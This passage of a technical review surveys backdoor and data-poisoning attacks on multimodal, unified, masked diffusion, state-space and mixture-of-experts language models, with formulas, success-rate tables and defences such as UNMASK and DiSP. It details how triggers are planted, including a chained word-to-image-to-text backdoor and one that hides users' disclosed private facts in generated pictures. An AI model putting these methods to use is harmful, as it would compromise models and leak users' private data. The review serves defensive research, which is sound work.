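Both searches ran on backdoored models, so comparing them can't measure how much the backdoor contributed. The general search did as well or better on two of the eight combinations without using the trigger. Adversarial inputs worked well on PandaGPT's clean connector, so some of these images might have produced the same output on a clean model. The vector-writing test is better evidence that the backdoor matters, since the inserted vectors belong to the trigger, but writing the same vectors into a clean model would still be a useful check. A clean model would probably not start insulting people because of one unusual word, but it might respond oddly when that word's vector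 fills a tenth of an image.

### When one trigger takes over

An attacker could also plant triggers in several modalities at once, hoping that they reinforce each other. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, found that this mostly failed in an image-editing diffusion model. They use the term "backdoor modality collapse" for cases where a backdoor is trained with triggers in several modalities but comes to depend on only some of them.

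They fine-tuned InstructPix2Pix, which takes a picture and a written instruction, on photographs of faces. The backdoor was meant to replace the output with a fixed picture. The image trigger was a visible object or shape, and the text trigger was a word or short phrase. In one version, every poisoned example had both triggers. In the other, the poisoned examples were split equally between those with only the image trigger, those with only the text trigger and those with both. The attack works by poisoning the data, but the general loss in the paper also has an adjustable weight for poisoned examples, which only an attacker with training access could set.

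Two measures describe the result, and both use a score v, which is the similarity of the model's output to the attacker's picture minus its similarity to the correct result. CLIP turns all three into vectors so that they can be compared. The score is v(∅) without triggers, v(I) with only the image trigger, v(T) with only the text trigger and v(IT) with both.

Trigger modality attribution measures each trigger's contribution. For the image trigger it is

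$$\phi_I=\tfrac12\big[v(I)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(IT)-v(T)\big]$$

which averages what the image trigger adds by itself and what it adds when the text trigger is already there. Swapping I and T gives the text trigger's contribution. This is a Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit for a joint result. Cross-trigger interaction measures whether the triggers together do more than the sum of their separate effects:

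$$\mathcal{I}=v(IT)-v(I)-v(T)+v(\varnothing)$$

A positive value means that they strengthen each other, and a negative value means that they overlap or interfere.

Wang and colleagues tested three trigger pairs, both versions of the poisoning, and base poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. In all 18 settings, the text trigger contributed far more (0.74 to 1.00) than the image trigger (0.004 to 0.14), and the interaction was always slightly negative (−0.22 to −0.006).

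In one setting, the image trigger was eyeglasses, the text trigger was "anonymous", and both appeared in 5% of the training examples. The image trigger's contribution was 0.11, the text trigger's was 0.89, and the interaction was −0.22. Given how these measures are defined, this implies that the image trigger alone raised the score by about 0.22, the text trigger alone by 1.00, and the two together by 1.00. The image trigger therefore added nothing when the text trigger was present.

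The model could learn the image triggers when it had no text trigger to learn. In runs with only one kind of trigger, image triggers succeeded 60.9% to 77.6% of the time, and text triggers 99.6%. The paper doesn't give the poison rate for these runs, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

Wang and colleagues suggest that text gives a stronger and more consistent training signal, so the model learns the text trigger first and the image trigger then adds little. They also suggest that training may discard fine image details that are hard to align with text. They don't test either explanation. The task may also have favoured text, because on clean examples the model only had to reproduce the input photograph and could ignore the caption. A word that mattered only when the backdoor was present would then be easy to learn as a trigger. The balance between text and image triggers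 might be different in another model, or in an editing task where the instructions mattered.

### Why the findings are compatible

Modality collapse concerns which signals a model learns to depend on during training, while backdoor infection and the connector attack concern which inputs an attacker can compute afterwards. A model that depends entirely on a text trigger can still react to an image that imitates the trigger's vector. Backdoor infection starts with a model that learned its trigger only from text.

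This doesn't mean that infection would work on the image editor. InstructPix2Pix encodes the picture and the instruction separately and doesn't place them in one sequence for self-attention, so an image may have no way of imitating a word there. (Unified models raise a further possibility, in which an image the model generates under a backdoor influences the text it writes next.)

None of the three papers shows an ordinary trigger transferring on its own to a modality the attacker didn't poison when the attacker has access only to the data. The connector attack requires control of the connector's training, and both this attack and backdoor infection require a separate calculation for each input that activates the backdoor. In the collapse experiments, the image and text triggers had unrelated meanings, such as a stop sign and "latte coffee", and the researchers trained the model on both.

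The closest result so far is probably Zhong and colleagues' mismatch backdoor. The models learned it from edited images, and reworded questions also triggered it. But the trigger was a disagreement between the picture and the question, so it involved both modalities from the start. In a direct test, researchers would poison only text, using a word for something visible as the trigger, and then show the model ordinary photographs of that thing with clean questions. They would also need an unpoisoned model and photographs of other things as controls, since several of the text-backdoored models misbehaved when shown any photograph.

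## Unified generators and diffusion language models

A unified autoregressive model can generate an image and then write about it, so a single backdoor can change both outputs. A masked diffusion language model starts with a blank answer and fills in the words over several steps, in no fixed order. Both models use their own unfinished output as input, but they generate it in different orders, which might change how a backdoor spreads.

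### One sequence of text and image tokens

A unified autoregressive model assigns a sequence of text and image tokens the probability

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, whether they are text or image. If a user asks for a picture with a caption, the model first generates the image tokens, then predicts the caption from both the request and the image.

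An attacker can use this to join two learned links. The first connects a trigger word w to an altered image v, such as a street scene with a particular logo on a poster. The second connects images like v to a text s that the attacker has chosen. No training example has to connect the word to the text, because the model supplies the image that joins them. The probability of getting both outputs is

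$$P(v,s\mid w)=P(v\mid w)\;P(s\mid w,v)$$

so the full attack can't succeed more often than the first link does. The first link alone is an ordinary backdoor in a text-to-image model. (Poisoning can also change how such a model draws a whole concept, without any trigger.)

### Testing the chain

*Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on Liquid, which uses one shared network for text and images, and on Janus-Pro, which keeps image generation and image interpretation more separate.

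In the data-only version, the attacker contributes pairs that match a request containing the trigger word with an altered image, and pairs that match an altered image with the attacker's text. These poisoned pairs made up 1% of the fine-tuning data. In the version with training access, the attacker needs no outside pictures, because a frozen copy of the model generates the target image when the prompt explicitly requests it. The attacker trains the model to produce the same image tokens when the request contains only the trigger word, then trains the second link, from the image to the attacker's text, and releases the altered model.

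The table gives attack success rates over 1,000 requests. An image counts as a success if a Gemini 2.5 classifier detects the target in it, and a text counts as a success if it contains a chosen keyword.

| Access and target | Liquid: image | Liquid: text | Liquid: both | Janus-Pro: image | Janus-Pro: text | Janus-Pro: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only: rainbow flag | 58.8% | 79.2% | 48.4% | 91.0% | 98.9% | 90.3% |
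| Data-only: anarchy symbol | 59.4% | 94.8% | 57.2% | 78.9% | 99.8% | 78.8% |
| Data-only: pear logo | 32.8% | 69.6% | 28.3% | 21.7% | 32.4% | 20.3% |
| Training access: rainbow flag | 58.2% | 93.4% | 57.8% | 41.3% | 88.2% | 35.0% |
| Training access: smoking | 68.4% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 45.3% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Training access: McDonald's | 45.8% | 82.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% | 78.3% | 41.1% |

Averaged over its three targets, the data-only attack produced both outputs 63.1% of the time on Janus-Pro and 44.6% on Liquid. With training access, the averages were 38.5% on Janus-Pro and 55.4% on Liquid. The poisoned models never produced both outputs without the trigger.

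Oddly, the attacker with more power did worse on Janus-Pro. For the rainbow flag, the only target common to both versions, the success rate fell from 90.3% to 35.0%. The frozen copy is a likely reason, since Janus-Pro drew a recognisable rainbow flag only 43.6% of the time even when asked directly. The run with training access was also much shorter. Braun and colleagues point out that an attacker with training access could also add outside pictures, so the lower figures reflect the method they tested and not a limit on what such an attacker could do.

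The attacker's text often appeared even when the classifier found no symbol in the image. With the anarchy symbol on Liquid, the classifier found no symbol in 40.6% of images, yet about 93% of those still led to the attacker's text. Braun and colleagues suggest that partial traces of the symbol are enough to trigger the text. The model might also react to another feature that the poisoned images share, because a single image generator made all of them.

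To check that the chain runs through the image, they replaced the second link with two alternatives, using the rainbow flag as the target. The table gives the rate for both outputs together and, in brackets, the rate for requests without a trigger.

| Second link | Liquid, data-only | Janus-Pro, data-only | Liquid, training access | Janus-Pro, training access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word to text | 14.8% (0%) | 22.7% (0%) | 9.8% (0%) | 5.4% (0%) |
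| Arbitrary image to text | 36.2% (11.0%) | 58.8% (13.3%) | 10.2% (4.0%) | 42.1% (20.9%) |
| Altered image to text | 48.4% (0%) | 90.3% (0%) | 57.8% (0%) | 35.0% (0%) |

Connecting the word directly to the text worked poorly, apparently because the model has to generate a whole image between the two. Using arbitrary images created a backdoor that also activated without the trigger. When the attacker had training access to Janus-Pro, arbitrary images produced both outputs more often than the altered images did, but the false-activation rate was 20.9%, which a tester would soon notice.

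The second link, from image to text, also works without the first. Braun and colleagues collected 300 new pictures containing the anarchy symbol, some from the web and some machine-generated, and showed them to the poisoned Janus-Pro with no trigger word. It wrote the attacker's text for 84% of them. The attacker had trained this link, so the result doesn't show a trigger crossing to a new modality on its own.

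These results come from fine-tuning. Braun and colleagues justify the data-only attack partly by citing the danger of web-scraped training sets, but they did not poison a model's pretraining, where far more clean data would dilute the altered pairs.

### Training on pairs in both directions

A developer can train a unified model on the same image-text pair twice, once to generate the image from the text and once to write the text from the image. Some developers use entirely separate datasets for the two tasks, others reverse half of their pairs, and Liquid's developers reversed 20%.

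Reversing the pairs interferes with the attack because both links share an altered image. A reversed pair from the first link trains the model to output the original request when given the altered image, but the second link trains it to output the attacker's text for the same image. Braun and colleagues tested this on Liquid against the data-only attack, using each direction half the time. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from a reference set, so lower is better. POPE tests whether a model correctly identifies the objects in a picture, and higher is better.

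| Target | Both outputs, before | Both outputs, after | FID, before | FID, after | POPE, before | POPE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow flag | 48.4% | 0.0% | 11.5 | 12.4 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| Anarchy symbol | 57.2% | 2.4% | 10.6 | 12.1 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| Pear logo | 28.3% | 7.8% | 10.8 | 12.3 | 77.4 | 77.0 |

Image quality became slightly worse and image understanding hardly changed, which is a small loss for such a large drop. The explanation seems incomplete, though, because a model that had learned both answers equally well might still give the attacker's text about half the time. The test measures only the two outputs together, so it doesn't show which link failed, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor affecting only one kind of output can survive. They also didn't try the defence on Janus-Pro, where the data-only attack was strongest, or against an attacker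 who expects it. An attacker who controls training can ignore the defence.

Three of four existing scanners flagged almost no requests containing triggers. The fourth, a gibberish detector, caught 70% of requests in which the attacker had replaced a letter with an identical-looking Greek one, but only 4% to 6% of those in which the trigger was an ordinary word.

### Models that write token by token and draw by diffusion

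Some unified models generate text one token at a time but make images by diffusion. Attacks on diffusion models are older than attacks on unified ones. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022) describes an early attack that alters both the training data and the diffusion steps, so the attacker needs access to the training process.

The group that studied Liquid has since trained two of these hybrids, BAGEL and OmniGen2, to leak private facts (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026, *The Poisoned Conversation*). If a user mentions being pregnant, for example, and later asks for an unrelated picture in the same chat, the model adds an invisible watermark to that picture. Anyone with the attacker's decoder can then learn the fact from the picture, even if the user ran the model on their own computer and shared only the picture.

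The attacker first trains one small network to add a hidden message to an image's internal representation and another, the decoder, to read it back. They then fine-tune the hybrid to add the message only when the earlier chat contains the trigger, a disclosure of a particular kind of personal fact, using a frozen copy to keep its other pictures normal. At a 1% false-alarm rate on pictures from chats without a disclosure, the decoder flagged 70.0% of pictures from chats with one, averaged over 13 kinds of personal fact. On OmniGen2, it flagged every picture from chats that disclosed depression, even with three unrelated exchanges between the disclosure and the request. Resizing, blurring and JPEG compression made little difference at a 5% false-alarm rate.

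Without the attack, BAGEL's images revealed almost nothing about the earlier chat. OmniGen2's images sometimes revealed part of it, especially after a mention of pregnancy, but the signs were visible in the images. The simplest protection is to start a new chat before asking for an image. Generic image-forensics tests did not reliably detect the watermark.

These experiments show that an attacker with training access can create a link from text to image in a hybrid model. Braun and colleagues mention a data-only version but didn't test it, and their attack has no link from the image back to text. They also left out Show-o2, another unified model, because it made little use of earlier chat when generating images. Data-only attacks on BAGEL, OmniGen2 and Show-o2 are therefore untested here, as is the full chain from word to image to text in any of the three.

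### Filling in a masked answer

A masked diffusion language model learns by restoring missing words. Training takes an answer y and picks a share t between 0 and 1. It then hides each token with probability t, replacing it with a mask symbol M. The model sees the question q, any image x and the partly masked answer y_t, and predicts all the hidden tokens at once. With a simple masking schedule, the loss is

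$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{t,\,y_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i:\,y_t^i=\mathrm{M}}\log p_\theta\big(y^i\mid x,q,y_t\big)\right]$$

The sum covers only hidden tokens, and the factor 1/t compensates for their smaller number when t is small. To answer a question, the model starts with nothing but masks, predicts every position, keeps some of the predictions and repeats. If it has reached "The ___ sat on the mat", it can use the words on both sides to fill the gap, whereas an autoregressive model would have to generate that word before the rest of the sentence.

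With data-only access, the attacker changes what goes into the loss. A poisoned example contains a trigger in q or x and has the attacker's answer as y, and training masks and restores that answer like any other. An attacker with training access can also change the masking itself. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, did this in an attack called ShadowMask. In poisoned examples, some of the hidden positions hold the trigger g in place of the mask symbol. If y′ is the attacker's answer and ỹ_t is the version with masks and triggers, the loss becomes

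$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}=-\mathbb{E}_{t,\,\tilde y_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i:\,\tilde y_t^i\in\{\mathrm{M},\,g\}}\log p_\theta\big(y'^i\mid q,\tilde y_t\big)\right]$$

The model therefore learns to treat the trigger as another kind of blank and fill it with the attacker's text. Clean examples still use the ordinary loss.

### Is data-only poisoning enough?

Cao and colleagues trained a model with 139 million parameters from scratch on two text collections, at poison rates from 0.1% to 2.5%. ShadowMask succeeded nearly 100% of the time at 0.1%. Attacking by retraining part of a clean released model required 1%. Ordinary data poisoning did much worse, even at ten times the poison rate. At 1%, it produced a 36-token target 53% of the time, compared with 95% for ShadowMask, and a one-token target less than 2% of the time. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a larger model that answers questions, ShadowMask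 always succeeded, while the share of acceptable answers to ordinary questions fell from 85.3% to 82.0%.

Data poisoning can work against these models, so Cao and colleagues' conclusion that it is ineffective is too strong. In *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) used poisoned data alone to backdoor LLaDA-V and LaViDa, which answer questions about images. A patch on the picture made the models refuse to answer, insert a fixed phrase or call a dog a boat. The attacks succeeded 90.0% to 98.5% of the time, and at most 2.5% of clean pictures produced the attacker's output.

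The poison rates were far higher, however. Wan and colleagues poisoned 20% of a small fine-tuning set, and 40% for the dog task on LaViDa, where the attack wasn't reliable at lower rates. They also trained only the connector of an existing model and put the trigger in the image. So data-only poisoning can work on a masked diffusion model when the attacker supplies a large part of a small dataset, as a malicious customer of a fine-tuning service could. It is much less clear whether it works at the rates an outside contributor could manage.

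### Defences that use the masks

Cao and colleagues tried several defences that need no knowledge of the trigger. Deleting fewer than 10% of the words in a question mostly left the attack success rate above 90%, and deleting more made ordinary answers worse. Paraphrasing lowered the success rate only from 100% to 94.9%, and reduced the share of acceptable answers from 82.8% to 66.4%. They also report that when they continued training on clean text, the backdoor lasted longer than one planted by ordinary data poisoning.

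In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) then adapted seven existing detectors and compared them with their own, UNMASK. They tested the detectors on 40 backdoored versions of four models: LLaDA-8B-Instruct, Dream-7B, MMaDA-8B and LLaDA2.0-mini. Of the backdoors, 32 came from ShadowMask and eight from BadDLM, which also changes the training objective. Several of the researchers, including Cao, had also worked on ShadowMask.

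The best adapted detector flags words to which the model assigns low probability in context. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught only 54.8% of triggered questions, because many harmless words also have low probability. STRIP, which looks for predictions that stay stable when the input changes, caught fewer than 10% in every group of tests. ConfGuard, which looks for a run of output tokens with unusually high confidence, caught between 0% and 50%. This is unsurprising because the model may not generate neighboring tokens one after another.

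UNMASK combines two measurements for each word in the question. The first is influence: the detector masks the word and measures how much the predictions for the still-blank answer change. The second is independence. If c is the probability the model gives the word when it can see the rest of the question, and m is the probability when the whole question is masked, then

$$\text{suspicion}=\text{influence}\times\frac{m}{m+c}$$

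Suppose "Please" is the trigger in the request "Please write a function that sorts a list". In this example, which uses invented numbers, masking either "Please" or "list" changes the predictions by 2 units because both affect the answer. "list" is predictable from its context (c = 0.2, m = 0.001), so its score is 2 × 0.005 = 0.01. "Please" is much less predictable (c = 0.002, m = 0.008), so its score is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

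At the same 5% false-alarm rate, UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggered questions and identified the trigger word more than 99% of the time. It needs to measure both influence and independence, because influence alone did no better than chance in one setting and independence alone caught only 66% in another. The check takes a single prediction step, so it finishes before the model writes anything. An autoregressive model can't easily run this check, because it has no mask symbol and can't restore a word from what comes after it.

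To remove the backdoor, Wang and colleagues insert the suspected trigger into 512 clean prompts and train the model to respond as a frozen copy of it does to the same prompts without the trigger. The average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, while the average quality score for ordinary answers barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56 on a five-point scale. The largest drop in quality was from 3.76 to 3.38.

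Wan and colleagues' defence for image triggers, DiSP, uses a similar idea but requires the poisoned training set. It finds the image vectors that most affect the model's first predictions, masks 30% to 50% of them and has the poisoned model answer every training example again. The masking probably hides the trigger, so the new answers are mostly normal. The defender then retrains the model on the original images with these answers. The table gives attack success rates on LLaDA-V.

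| Defence | Refusal | Inserted phrase | Dog called a boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| Remove 30% of the weights | 82.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% |
| Remove all poisoned examples, then retrain | 95.0% | 74.5% | 78.5% |
| DiSP | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Retraining on perfectly filtered data left most of the backdoor in place. The retraining presumably started from the poisoned model and failed for the same reason as ordinary clean training on poisoned CLIP models, where no clean example contained the trigger. Wan and colleagues' method and UNMASK's removal step both work by pairing the trigger with a normal answer. The choice of which vectors to mask matters, since masking random ones left the attack success rate at 88% or more.

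An attacker who knows about UNMASK can try to hide the change in the first predictions. When Wang and colleagues penalized that change while training a BadDLM backdoor, the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 6%. Triggers of several words were only slightly harder to detect. All 40 main tests used attacks with training access, so it is unclear how well UNMASK would detect a backdoor planted through data alone. A trigger that depended on the style of a whole question would probably be harder to find, because UNMASK scores one token at a time.

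### Does the order of generation matter?

In a unified autoregressive model, the attack passes through a finished image before it reaches the text. A defender could inspect that image, but when Liquid generated the attacker's text in the anarchy test, the classifier found the symbol in only 60% of the accompanying images. Hiding the image from the model while it writes should break the second link, from image to text, more reliably, but it would also stop the model from describing its own image. Braun and colleagues didn't test this approach. Their defence acts earlier, by preventing the two links from forming together.

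A masked diffusion model has no finished intermediate output to inspect. Every position in the answer can react to the trigger in the first step, and Wang and colleagues' analysis indicates that a word's influence is greatest, on average, before any of the answer is visible. Cao and colleagues varied the number of steps from 32 to 1,024 and the ShadowMask backdoor succeeded every time, so it doesn't seem to need many steps to take effect. The best time to intervene is therefore before the model starts generating the answer.

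The order of generation changes where a defender can look, but there is little evidence that it makes a model harder to poison. An autoregressive model also reads the whole request before generating its first word, so a trigger can affect it immediately. The two-link chain depends on the model reading the image it generated, whether it did so token by token or by diffusion. None of these studies poisoned both designs with the same data at the same rate, which a fair comparison would require. Models that restore text and image tokens together would be especially informative to test, because neither output has to come first and the chain might run in either direction.

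## State-space models and mixture-of-experts models

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each new token can draw directly on every earlier one. A state-space model instead compresses all earlier input into a fixed-size memory, so the effect of a brief trigger might fade before the model answers. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, so a backdoor might sit in subnetworks that ordinary inputs rarely reach. The studies below test image classifiers and text models, and none poisons a multimodal model.

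### How a signal fades, and how a model can keep it

A state-space model reads a sequence one element at a time, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. Its memory is known as the hidden state. For a single number h in that memory, the update at step t is

$$h_t = a_t\,h_{t-1} + b_t\,x_t$$

where x_t is the new input, b_t sets how strongly it counts, and a_t is a decay factor between 0 and 1. Suppose a_t is always 0.9. A trigger raises the state by 1, and the inputs after it add nothing. Fifty steps later, 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 of the signal remains.

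Mamba, the best-known design of this kind, doesn't use a fixed decay. It calculates a positive number Δ_t from each input, and in simplified form the decay is

$$a_t = e^{-\Delta_t}$$

A large Δ_t mostly replaces the old state, and a small one preserves it. If the model has learned to set Δ_t to 0.001 for the 50 inputs after the trigger, the decay factor is about 0.999 per input and about 95% of the signal survives. A weak signal can also persist if it keeps arriving, as the last row shows.

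| Signal and decay factor | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal of 1, decay 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.072 | 0.005 |
| One signal of 1, decay 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.951 |
| A signal of 0.1 at every step, decay 0.9 | 0.651 | 0.928 | 0.995 |

Training on poisoned data can weaken the protection that fading provides. The loss on a poisoned example falls only if the trigger still affects the state when the model produces its output, so the model can learn to preserve the trigger.

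### Patch triggers on Vision Mamba

Vision Mamba applies this design to image patches. In *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2024) compared it with DeiT, a vision transformer, under attacks that don't change the training procedure. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, a patch trigger succeeded 54.9% of the time on Vision Mamba and 99.4% on DeiT. The trigger was also less effective on Vision Mamba for a set of German traffic signs. But on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 categories, it succeeded 99.2% of the time on Vision Mamba and 95.5% on DeiT.

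Fading alone does not seem to explain the CIFAR-10 result, because it should have made the trigger weak on ImageNet too. Vision Mamba also reads the patches in both directions, so a patch far from the end of one pass is close to the end of the other. Lee and colleagues conclude that Vision Mamba is about as vulnerable as vision transformers. They also find it less robust than MambaOut, a similar network without the state-space component. If the state-space memory were protective, Vision Mamba should have been more robust than MambaOut.

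Evidence on VMamba, a related model that scans an image along several paths, is harder to use. *BadScan* (Deshmukh, Nagaonkar and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a vision transformer and two other kinds of network at a poisoning ratio of 0.33, and concluded that visual state-space models are generally robust to existing attacks. However, it scored the attacks by a ratio of accuracies, which doesn't show how often a model gave the attacker's chosen answer, and a third of the data is far more than most outside contributors could poison. *When Visual State Space Model Meets Backdoor Attacks* (Nagaonkar, Tripathi and Mishra, 2025) reports new attacks that fool VMamba on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K and outperform earlier ones.

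### BadViM's answer to fading

Wu and Zhang (2025) accept the fading explanation, which they call "memory attenuation", and design an attack around it in *BadViM*. Their attacker has training access. The trigger is a faint pattern at frequencies to which the model is especially sensitive. It covers the whole image, so every patch renews the signal. The last row of the fading table describes this case.

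They also add a term to the training loss that acts on the hidden state directly. If h_N is the final state for a triggered image and h_target is the average final state for clean images of the attacker's chosen class, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}} = \lVert h_N - h_{\text{target}}\rVert^2$$

It pulls triggered images towards the middle of the class they are meant to imitate. At a poison rate of 10%, the attack produced these results on CIFAR-10 and on 100 categories of ImageNet.

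| Model | Success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, without → with backdoor | Success, ImageNet | Clean accuracy, without → with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Mamba | 99.8% | 88.0% → 88.0% | 99.9% | 78.7% → 78.6% |
| VMamba | 99.5% | 86.7% → 86.1% | 100.0% | 81.8% → 81.2% |
| MambaOut | 98.0% | 88.1% → 87.5% | 98.9% | 83.5% → 82.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 100.0% | 95.1% → 95.0% | 99.8% | 78.5% → 78.2% |

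The attack clearly works on Vision Mamba, but it works about as well on MambaOut and ResNet-18, which have no state-space memory. Its high success rate therefore doesn't show that the hidden state is a special weakness, which is what Wu and Zhang argue. They didn't test the spread-out trigger and the extra loss term separately, and they didn't include a vision transformer.

An attacker may not need training access. Lee and colleagues had already tried a trigger that recurs in every patch, and in Wu and Zhang's own comparison it succeeded 97.9% of the time on Vision Mamba with the ImageNet subset. Dropping patches, shuffling them or compressing the image left that trigger's success rate above 93% and BadViM's above 98%.

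Some of the other comparisons are unreliable. Wu and Zhang list success rates of 8% and 6% for BadScan on VMamba, but those numbers match the model's accuracy on triggered images in the original BadScan paper, where a low value means a strong attack. The same rows give clean accuracies of 94% and 93%, well above those of Wu and Zhang's own unpoisoned VMamba, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same trained models.

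The evidence suggests that Vision Mamba's apparent resistance reflects a badly matched trigger more than a safer architecture. An isolated patch worked poorly against Vision Mamba on two datasets but well on a third, and a repeated pattern worked well even when the attacker had no control over training. A real architectural advantage would have to persist when the attacker uses the best available trigger for each model, with the same access and poison rate.

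### Two attacks that don't poison training data

In BadScan, unlike BadViM, the attacker changes the program that defines the network. VMamba normally scans image patches along fixed paths. The altered version checks each image for a trigger and, if it finds one, switches to different scanning patterns that make the model misread the image. The attack doesn't steer the model toward a particular wrong answer. Deshmukh and colleagues report that it survives complete retraining, which makes sense because retraining replaces the weights but not the program. BadScan is a component release, so cleaning the training set wouldn't help. A builder would have to inspect the code or use a trusted copy.

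"Hidden state poisoning" doesn't involve training either. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) uses the term for short phrases in a prompt that make a model forget what it has just processed. Such a phrase causes a strong decay of the state and adds new information to it. In the fading example, a single later input with Δ_t = 5 would reduce the preserved 0.951 to 0.006. The attack is closely related to prompt injection.

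Le Mercier and colleagues asked true-or-false questions about research abstracts, placing the attack phrase after the relevant abstracts. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Mamba-2.8b scored 0.24 without an attack and an average of 0.09 with seven different phrases. Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data, scored only 0.03 without an attack, so the phrases could hardly lower its score. SmolLM3-3B, a stronger transformer, stayed at 0.98 or above, but its extra instruction tuning makes it a less direct comparison. Jamba-1.7-Mini, a large hybrid built mostly from Mamba blocks with some attention layers, withstood the plain-language phrases, but its score collapsed with some phrases that the researchers had optimised using its weights.

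These results also suggest that forgetting may not always protect state-space models against triggers, because the update that lets an early signal fade can also let a strong late one dominate.

### How a router chooses experts

In a mixture-of-experts language model, many layers contain a set of small networks called experts, plus a router that chooses between them for each token. The router gives every expert a score, turns the scores into weights and keeps the K highest. Suppose a layer has four experts, keeps two, and gives them weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 for a particular token. Only the first two experts process that token. The next token may go to a different pair, and so may the same token in the next layer. For a token's vector q, the layer's output is

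$$\text{output}(q)=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }K}\alpha_i\,E_i(q)$$

where E_i(q) is the output of expert i and α_i is its weight. Some models add a few shared experts that process every token.

If an attacker changes the output of expert i by d_i(q), the direct effect on the layer's output is the sum of α_i d_i(q) over the altered experts that the router selects. If the router selects none of them, the effect is zero. An attacker can therefore preserve the model's behaviour on clean inputs by altering experts that the router rarely selects for ordinary inputs but does select for inputs containing the trigger.

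### Backdoors in little-used experts

*BADMOE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) bases an attack on this principle. The attacker downloads a public model, measures which experts the router uses least for a chosen task, and computes a short trigger that the router sends to those experts. The attacker then fine-tunes two experts in one layer, along with adapters in the attention layers, on data in which 1% of examples contain the trigger. The router stays unchanged. The attacker needs the model's weights and control of the fine-tuning, and then has to persuade others to download the result. Nobody else trains on the poisoned examples, so the low poison rate is weak evidence of what an outsider could do by contributing training data.

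The table shows attack success rates, averaged over three training runs. In each layer, Mixtral uses two of eight experts per token, OLMoE uses eight of 64, and DeepSeek-MoE uses six of 64 plus shared experts.

| Task and attacker's output | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment: "Positive" | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| News topic: "Sports" | 99.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
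| Emotion in tweets: "Anger" | 61.6% | 76.3% | 92.6% |
| Open requests: insult the user | 97.8% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Open requests: refuse | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

The poisoned models' clean accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points lower than that of models given the same fine-tuning without poison. Ratings of ordinary answers dropped by at most 0.07 on a ten-point scale. The emotion results varied widely between runs, by about 18 to 20 points on Mixtral and OLMoE.

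Wang and colleagues also tested whether the two altered experts carry the backdoor. Restoring those experts' original weights reduced the attack's success rate from at least 98% to zero on all three models. Restoring two other experts made no difference. Clean inputs sent through the altered experts didn't produce the insult, so the backdoor needs the trigger as well as routing through those experts.

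Little-used experts are convenient for the attack but not essential. When the attacker altered Mixtral's busiest experts instead, the attack produced the insult 84.5% of the time and succeeded every time for news topics. Even the little-used experts chosen on Mixtral each processed about a fifth of the tokens in ordinary prompts, compared with a quarter if all experts were used equally.

An ordinary backdoor with a fixed phrase as its trigger also worked when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the experts, succeeding 98.0% of the time on Mixtral and 100.0% on OLMoE. Sparse routing therefore gives a model no evident protection against simple poisoned examples, at least during fine-tuning. The computed trigger's main benefit was surviving a filter that deletes out-of-place words. The filter cut the fixed phrase's success rate by about 60 percentage points, but the computed trigger's by only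 1 to 3 points on Mixtral and 17 to 19 on OLMoE.

### The dynamic-routing attack

*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents BadSwitch, an attack that selects the experts whose gradients differ most between triggered and clean examples, meaning the ones that training on the trigger changes most. It then restricts triggered inputs to these experts, while clean inputs can still use all experts. The attacker has access to training and poisons half of the examples.

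| Model | Success, review sentiment | Clean accuracy, before → after | Success, news topic | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | 90.4% | 86.3% → 86.8% | 99.5% | 88.3% → 91.5% |
| QwenMoE | 98.9% | 95.0% → 93.6% | 100.0% | 88.9% → 75.0% |
| DeepSeekMoE | 100.0% | 71.7% → 94.6% | 100.0% | 63.6% → 54.2% |

A builder might well notice the drops of 14 and 9 points in the news task. The restricted routing raises a larger question about what access the attack requires. Inputs to a deployed model aren't labeled as containing the trigger, so something has to detect it and change the route. According to Wang and colleagues, BadSwitch therefore requires control over how the model runs after training, which would make it more like BadScan than data poisoning.

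In a retest with normal routing, an adapted version of the attack succeeded between 0% and 15.7% of the time. That is surprisingly low for a model trained on 50% poisoned data, since ordinary poisoning often worked with only 1%. Training with restricted routes may have made the backdoor depend on them, or the adaptation may have weakened the attack. The original results hold only for an attacker who can also alter the routing while the model is in use.

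### Do routes and hidden states help a defender?

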